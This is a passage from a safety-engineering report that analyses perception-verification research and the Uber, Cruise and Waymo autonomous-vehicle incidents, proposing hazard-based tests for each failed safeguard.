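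In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) later removed part of the problem by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They built an error table for each lighting condition and calculated the worst-case probability of failure over 40 moves, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

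| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is a reasonable average for a mixture of bright and dark journeys, but it doesn't describe either condition. With separate tables, an operator can see that restricting the system to bright conditions would remove about nine-tenths of the modelled risk. The operator would then need a reliable way to detect when the light is too poor.

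Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for journeys on which nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. Suppose that every stretch begins within some set of acceptable starting conditions, has at most a probability ε of failure, and leaves a surviving aircraft within the same set. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε at 1%, 20 stretches could have a risk of up to 18%. The method handles changes in lighting between stretches, but within each stretch it draws every error independently. It also relies on an expert to name the conditions that matter. The afternoon shadow that Fremont and colleagues describe occurs in bright light, so a split by brightness alone would not isolate it.

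*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) checks a model's assumptions about perception against data from a new environment, and weakens the safety guarantee if those assumptions no longer seem to hold. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images, and uses aircraft taxiing to test whether those images are faithful to held-out ones. It runs the full verification procedure only on an emergency braking task, so it adds no safety result for taxiing.

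### Aviation rules are still being written

Aviation standards for conventional software call for tracing requirements down to individual lines of code, which engineers cannot do for TaxiNet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance with separate assurance objectives for learned components. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends a statistical analysis tool to help meet those objectives for a network that guides an uncrewed aircraft along a runway, and combines the tool with a runtime monitor.

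Binding rules are taking longer. EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance.

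A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on the industry's own standard since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Some supporting material has later target dates, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists June 2027 for a paper on what the guidelines lack for reinforcement learning.

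## Two self-driving car accidents in which safeguards failed: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The TaxiNet calculations end when the monitor hands over to a pilot or another fail-safe, and they assume that the fail-safe works. Safeguards failed in two accidents involving self-driving cars on public roads. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its human supervisor was looking down at her phone. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

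### Tempe: an object that kept changing class

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's data. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a street-lit road while a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across it where there was no crossing. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

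| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
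| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a car should not hit a cyclist or an unknown object either. More seriously, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. It then predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The sensors followed the woman across the road for more than four seconds, but the software kept no lasting record that she was walking towards the car's lane.

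Even a correct classification as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside marked crossings. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over. It did not alert the supervisor when that second began. After the second ended, the car was designed to brake if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if harder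 braking would have made the impact less severe.

These rules almost entirely prevented automatic emergency braking. An emergency was defined as a situation that required more braking than the limits allowed, and after one second without braking it would require even more, unless the person had moved away or the prediction had changed. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

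Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. Even if it had started braking at once, without the one-second delay, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because Uber's limits made the braking build up so slowly. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

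### The factory brake that Uber had switched off

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not choose between commands from both systems.

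Volvo later simulated the accident with its automatic emergency braking left on, in effect a safety-specific test of that one safeguard. The engineers used the video to create 20 versions of the accident with different walking speeds and angles for the pedestrian, and assumed that nobody in the car reacted. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 versions, the car missed the pedestrian because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

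The simulation probably overstates how well the brake would have worked. It assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Its results for the three remaining collisions also imply that the brake cut the car's speed by more than 30 mph, although the NTSB gives 28 mph as the largest reduction it could achieve for a pedestrian. But a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom supports the general result. The test used the same model of car at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

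Neither test included Uber's radars, so neither shows that the brake would have worked alongside Uber's system. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. The Volvo brake now stayed on. The two systems did conflict, but the companies could have resolved this before the accident.

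### The human supervisor

Uber had suppressed its own system's braking and switched off Volvo's, so it depended on the supervisor, who was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards her phone 34% of the time the car was moving, so she would have been looking away at the start of about one emergency in three. In Tempe she looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

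Uber had trained its supervisors on a closed course, where motorised dummies moved out in front of them. Trainees on such a course expect something to happen, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone will react after supervising the same route 73 times, as the supervisor in Tempe had. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails. Improving a self-driving system can therefore make its human supervisor a less reliable safeguard.

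Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Cameras filmed the supervisors, but managers rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

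The hazard in Tempe was a car moving towards a person without braking in time. It arose partly because the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk and limited braking. Three safeguards could still have prevented the death, and each needed its own test. The tests below are illustrations and do not come from the NTSB.

| Safeguard | Illustrative test | Pass criterion |
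|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency braking | At night, move a soft dummy pushing a bicycle across an unmarked part of a test track while the car drives itself at 45 mph. Vary the walking speed, and force the software to change the dummy's class repeatedly | The car avoids the dummy in every run |
| Volvo's brake | Repeat with Uber's braking disabled and both sets of radars running | The brake performs as well as it does when a person is driving |
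| Supervisor | Late in an ordinary shift, divert the car to a closed course and disable its response to a dummy without telling the supervisor. A second person is ready to brake | The supervisor starts braking within two seconds of the dummy becoming visible |

Uber could have predicted the first result without running the test, because its own rules told the car not to brake hard in most emergencies. The third test is the least realistic, since a diversion to a closed course would make any supervisor more alert. Uber could have supplemented it by reviewing random samples of the video it already had. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the supervisor looked down 23 times.

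### San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its handling of the second accident and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's analysis redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and examines the safety engineering, which both firms had excluded.

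On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane while the car is about 6.6 metres short of the point of impact |
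| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car begins to command braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| +0.23 | not given | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| +1.83 | 0 | It sets off again to pull over |
| +5.8 | not given | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. The Cruise car could have avoided it only by commanding the brakes as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. Koopman is more critical of the car's driving before the impact, because the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane and did not slow down when the Nissan hit her a few feet away. After the impact, the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before driving on.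 Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver, by contrast, would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The software worked out where the car had been hit from the last recorded position of the object. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane.

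The car was already in the outermost lane. It moved anyway because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. If either the collision classification or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no sign that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person, but it also needed the person's location.

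Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already been criticised for cars that got stuck in the street. Engineers call the stopped state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this state does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk. Because a person was under the car, the attempt to reach it injured her further.

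A safeguard designed for a different purpose stopped the car and ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was obstructing a wheel, and the software classified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a loss of driving ability. Without this stop, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

### The recall and a test of the pull-over

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the collision detection software in 950 cars could wrongly make a car pull over after it hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to see when this could happen again. It then changed the software and reported that an updated car would have remained stationary in the October accident. This check is necessary, but it covers only one position of one person. The report does not give results for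 other positions or state whether the updated car can detect someone underneath it.

The hazard was a car moving while a person was underneath it. The causal factors were the blind area close to the car, reliance on the last recorded position, the map error, and a rule that let the car move again without anyone checking. The safeguard to test was the pull-over and the software that decides when to use it.

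For example, testers could place a soft dummy under a stationary car and simulate a side collision, which would normally make the car pull over. The car would pass only if it stayed still until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath. In further runs, the car would hit the dummy at low speed. The dummy would be lying, kneeling or stretching a limb to one side, and the lane edges in the map would be correct in some runs and incorrect in others. The testers should also simulate a minor side collision with another vehicle when no pedestrian is nearby. The car should still clear the lane then, because a fix that made it stop after every bump would bring back the hazard that pulling over is meant to prevent.

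Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait for remote staff before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. If the car had to wait for them, the remote staff would become a safeguard and would need testing too. The first clip the car sent them lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Cruise's incident team, relying on information from the remote staff, initially classified the accident as minor.

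The day after the accident, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people close to or underneath them. According to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing, the chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify a shutdown. The chief executive called the accident an "edge case". Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles, and this was their first accident that injured a pedestrian. But those miles did not test how a car responds to an injured pedestrian underneath it, which had happened only in this accident, when the car failed.

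Cruise says that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

### Which hazards could the companies have listed beforehand?

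The right test is easy to name after an accident. Beforehand, these hazards would have been on a long list with many others that never led to an accident. A fair assessment of what the companies missed has to rely on the information they had at the time.

For Tempe, that information was substantial. Uber's training covered pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and its supervisors told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while the car was driving itself. A hazard analysis that left them out would have ignored the company's own experience. Accident statistics would have been less helpful. Records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. None of Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode involved its car hitting a pedestrian, and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Pedestrians crossing between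 junctions remain a concern. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, lists an open investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old crossing this way in Santa Monica.

Uber needed no foresight to identify the suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo brake, because it had chosen both. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if a braking command is missing or late, and could have found the answer in Uber's own design rules. Uber also had evidence of inattentive supervisors. In the 11 months up to February 2018, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing the other nine. For decades, researchers had studied people's tendency to stop paying attention to reliable automation.

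A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle could have revealed that the software would switch back and forth between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". An analyst might not have predicted this, but the test follows from a much simpler entry on the list, a person crossing the road with something in their hands.

The objection is stronger for the San Francisco accident. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and few analysts would have written down a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another. However, pulling over with a person under the car is dangerous however the person got there. A cyclist could fall under the car, or the car could knock someone down without another vehicle being involved. Cruise had designed different responses for different collisions with people, so its engineers had clearly considered that the car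 might hit someone. Federal guidance from 2017 also listed behaviour after a crash among its 12 safety topics. Anyone who asked when pulling over would be dangerous should have thought of a person under the car. It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise did ask, because Quinn Emanuel and Exponent did not examine the company's safety processes.

However, it is unreasonable to expect an analyst to have predicted the exact cause, which was a raised leg that misled the lidar in a place where the map was also wrong. A test of the general hazard could still have revealed the problem, but only if the testers had tried the dummy in enough positions. Ten runs with the dummy lying flat and the map correct might all have passed.

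## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

A software fix can remove a known defect without removing the hazard. In November 2025, Waymo updated its driverless taxis because some had driven past school buses stopped for children. Within weeks, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded more violations. None of the cars hit a child, but a year later US regulators were still investigating whether the fix had worked.

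All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended (a hinged stop sign on the driver's side). Children may be crossing in front of the bus, hidden from passing traffic. The hazard is therefore a car passing the bus while these signals are on, and the mishap is the car hitting a child.

### How a prediction update made cars drive on

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, learned from a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, and opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million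 miles a week at the time, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and the update reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

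An analyst using STPA would call this an unsafe control action, because the command to move is dangerous beside a loading school bus, even though it is reasonable behind a city bus waiting to pull out. The older feature had not changed and acted as designed on the different predictions it received.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why more of its cars were passing school buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed a hotfix, an urgent software change, across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The hotfix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no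 collisions. The recall report does not describe the validation tests or the criteria for passing them.

The recall Waymo filed on 10 December for 3,067 cars did not change how they drove, because all of them had received the new software by 17 November.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Five of them came that month, after Waymo had issued a software update (Shepardson, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that does not explain the district's 20th citation, on 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus (Blad, *Schools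 Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented case, which happened on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was loading students on an undivided street. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind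 the car followed.

On these facts, the 12 January incident had a different cause from the autumn defect. The car stopped and stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information. As in Tempe, the system depended on a human safeguard that failed. Shepardson reports that the passing traffic prompted the car to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events and has not yet determined a probable cause. The agency is also examining an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

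On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) summarises the filing. NHTSA describes "a large number of reported incidents" and says most happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The agency lists eight citations from Austin but keeps Waymo's own count and the total confidential. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and NHTSA has not concluded that this one failed. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency aims to find "the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

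### Removing a cause and controlling the hazard

Waymo could make two claims for its hotfix. The first is that it removed a causal factor, in which the software misjudged that the car was blocking someone and so drove past a school bus. Engineers can check this by replaying the autumn encounters in simulation with both versions of the software. The old version should drive on and the new version should wait. If the old version also waits, the replay has not reproduced the defect, and the new version's result is not evidence that the hotfix worked. Engineers can also search the records of later incidents for the same misjudgment.

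The other claim is that the hotfix controlled the hazard, meaning that cars now pass stopped school buses rarely enough, whatever the reason. To support it, Waymo would need a limit on how often this may happen and evidence about every important cause. The wrong answer from Michigan counts against this claim, though it is compatible with the claim that the hotfix removed its target.

There were signs of other causes before January. By 1 December, Austin alone had reported 20 citations, but Waymo's recall report nine days later tied only 12 to the defect. At least eight of Austin's citations therefore had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet established. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), the Atlanta school district's count of six violations goes back to May 2025, so the August release cannot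 have caused any that happened in May.

### Why the number of violations is not enough

Allowing for the usual holidays, Austin counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to 20 November and five more in about five weeks of school up to mid-January. The weekly rate fell from roughly 1.5 to 1, a much smaller drop than in the raw counts. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from an 80% fall to almost a doubling.

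NHTSA's "majority" is also hard to interpret. The August software was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix, but nearly a year passed between the hotfix and the recall query. If NHTSA's count runs into autumn 2026, most incidents could fall after the hotfix even if the hotfix had halved the weekly rate.

Violations per week are a poor substitute for violations per encounter with a stopped bus, because a fleet meets more stopped buses when it grows or moves into more residential areas. The invented figures below show three ways to interpret 12 violations before a fix and 12 after it.

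| | Before the fix | After: much busier fleet | After: new cause appears | After: fix has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with stopped buses | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations caused by the defect | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Violations with other causes | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Violations per 10,000 encounters | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The fix removed the defect in either case. It cut the hazard by three-quarters if the fleet was busier, but made children no safer if the violations had a new cause. A new cause could arise if the change made cars ask remote staff for help more often and the staff made mistakes. Distinguishing the two cases requires the number of encounters with stopped school buses and the cause of each violation.

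In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and what caused each incident. It also asked when remote staff were allowed to let a car proceed, and what tests and criteria Waymo had used.

The number of reported violations also depends on how they are detected. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's figures come mainly from automatic cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's reports depend on someone noticing a violation. A city without bus cameras could have as many violations as Austin and report almost none.

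### A test for each cause

The causes in the table below come from the recall report, the two federal investigations and the general problem of recognising a bus's signals. The tests and pass criteria are examples written for this report, and Waymo may already run similar tests. Testers would run them in simulation or on a closed course with dummies in place of children.

| Causal factor | Test | Pass criterion |
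|---|---|---|
| Change in predicting other road users | Run the old and new software through the same several thousand simulated bus stops | The new software never predicts that a loading bus is about to move off, and passes no bus that the old software waited for |
| Perception of lights and stop arms | Approach a real bus from ahead, behind and a side street, in low sun and rain, with a truck hiding one of the arms | The car stops in every run, including those in which it can see only one of the signals |
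| Yielding logic | While the car waits for a bus, feed its planner a false report that it is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle | The car stays until the lights are off and the arms are in, then moves off promptly |
| Remote assistance | Mix clips of loading buses into agents' ordinary work. Separately, send a waiting car a wrong "No" | Agents' error rate stays below a set limit, and the car does not move past active signals after the wrong answer |
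| Other cars passing | Drive five cars past the bus, some from behind the waiting car | The car stays, and does not treat the traffic as a sign that it may go |

The yielding test simulates a prediction failure by giving the planner a false report, just as blocking the campus vehicle's detector tests its ultrasonic backup. If the car still stays stopped, a future prediction error should not send it past a bus. Yielding despite a false report gives stronger protection than correcting the one prediction error that Waymo found.

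Remote assistance needs separate tests of the agent and the car. Agents will sometimes be wrong, and a car that obeys every "No" will act on their mistakes. But a car that ignores every "No" could wait indefinitely behind an empty bus parked with its lights on. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No", since a wrong one could lead to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" delays the car by a few minutes. Two agents looking at the same poor video may still make the same mistake, so testers should include dim and partly blocked views.

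The factors also need to be tested together. On 12 January, other cars were passing, the Waymo car's reading of the signals was uncertain, and an agent gave a wrong answer. A car might pass the tests in all five rows separately but fail when these three conditions occur together.

### Regression tests that start from the hazard

In regression testing, developers rerun earlier tests after changing a program to check that they have not broken something that used to work. They usually add a test for every bug they fix. For Waymo's defect, the new test might replay one September encounter and require that the car not drive on. It would catch the same bug if it came back, but might miss another cause of the same hazard.

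A hazard-based regression test checks for the dangerous outcome. The car fails if it passes a school bus with active signals, whether the error came from prediction, perception or a remote agent. Testers vary the details of each known incident, such as the car's direction, the number of lanes and the order in which other vehicles pass. They also keep cases from the hazard analysis that have never happened on the road, because tests built only from past incidents can miss new kinds of failure.

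Deciding which changes should trigger these tests is harder. Waymo's August release altered prediction, which has no obvious connection with school buses. The change could even have improved average prediction accuracy while making the cars worse at predicting what a loading bus will do. To catch this, developers have to record which functions use the predictions and which hazards those functions can cause. Here, the record would show that the feature for priority vehicles uses the predictions and can cause a car to drive past a stopped bus.

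Because retraining a learned model can change its behaviour in any situation, the safest policy is to run the tests for every serious hazard before each release. Simulation makes this practical, and a smaller number of track tests can check the simulation. As with Cruise's pull-over, the tests should also include situations where the car should move, such as after a school bus's lights go off.

Koopman asks when the cars began passing stopped school buses. If they were doing so before August, Waymo either had not noticed or had not acted. If the problem was new, Waymo had missed it when validating the August release, and millions of good miles with earlier software had not shown how the new software would behave. Waymo's account supports the second explanation for this defect, but Atlanta's count suggests that the first may also be true of some violations.

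### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In January, he said the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Blad. After NHTSA opened the recall query, Waymo told reporters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

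Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, about 42 million times a year according to a survey-based estimate that Blad cites. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which works out to about one violation every 76,000 miles. At this rate, human drivers would commit about 26 violations over the 2 million miles that Waymo's fleet was driving each week in autumn 2025. Austin and Atlanta together had reported about that many Waymo violations in all of 2025. However, the estimate for human drivers is meant to include unreported violations, while the Waymo figures include only those that a camera or witness caught in two cities.

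Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion, roughly calculating that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. A fair comparison would use Austin's bus cameras, which record both Waymo's cars and human drivers, and divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo's public figure of "thousands" of encounters a week is too vague for this. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, especially because that period includes the start of a new school year, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

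The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety. By late January, Austin and Atlanta had reported about 33 violations between them. If these are typical, zero collisions is compatible with up to 9% of such violations causing one. Waymo also argues that its cars remained fully able to detect and avoid people while passing the buses. That ability is a safeguard, but it has limits when a child appears from behind a large vehicle. In the Santa Monica accident on 23 January, which did not involve a school bus, a girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

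### Whether to keep driving while a fix is unproven

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had finished its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In one of the incidents, a Waymo car moved off while a student who had just walked in front of it was still crossing the road. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient. The district repeated the request in January 2026 after further violations.

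Koopman argues that companies need criteria for standing down when there is proof that their cars keep breaking a safety rule, and that people outside the company should have a say in the decision. Koopman writes that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, although no human driver covers 2 million miles a week. Koopman also counts two failed fixes, but the recall report describes only one, the November hotfix.

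The main argument against a pause is that it would send passengers back to human drivers, who also pass school buses and, judging by Waymo's crash record, injure more people per mile. A reader replying to Koopman's post asks whether it is worth accepting a system that is safer overall but worse in some rare situations. That question is easier to answer because Waymo had options between full service and none. Koopman suggests, for example, putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online apps that track school buses to keep away from them. Either would have kept most of the benefit of the service. Once the citation of 1 December showed that violations were continuing, the case for some restriction of this kind was strong.

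Waymo has restricted driving in response to other hazards. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it was still developing a final fix. In May, after seven cars had entered freeway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

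After the freeway pause, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure in November, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state has barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows that its fixes work. Because a pause protects people only while it lasts, the evidence required to end it matters as much as the decision to start it.

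Waymo could collect that evidence for school buses, because its cars meet stopped buses far more often than they have serious crashes. It could first run tests like those in the table, then put safety drivers in some of its cars and count how often they have to intervene. If they didn't have to intervene in any of 3,000 representative encounters, the failure rate would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The fleet has thousands of encounters a week, so even a tenth of the cars could probably collect that many within a semester. The district and Waymo would still have to agree on whether one in 1,000 is low enough.

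## General-purpose AI models put into robots and other systems

Waymo develops the driving software, operates the cars and manages the remote staff who work with them, so its engineers can trace a violation through the whole system. With many newer robots, one company trains a general-purpose model and other companies connect it to their own machines. Google DeepMind released one such model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to outside developers in July 2026. It watches video, plans a task and hands each step to other software that moves the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can connect their own control programs for the model to call. In one demonstration, a four-legged robot fetches popcorn, and in another, a humanoid works with a two-armed robot. Google DeepMind has to test the model before anyone knows every robot, room and group of people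 it will work with.

### Upstream and downstream safety

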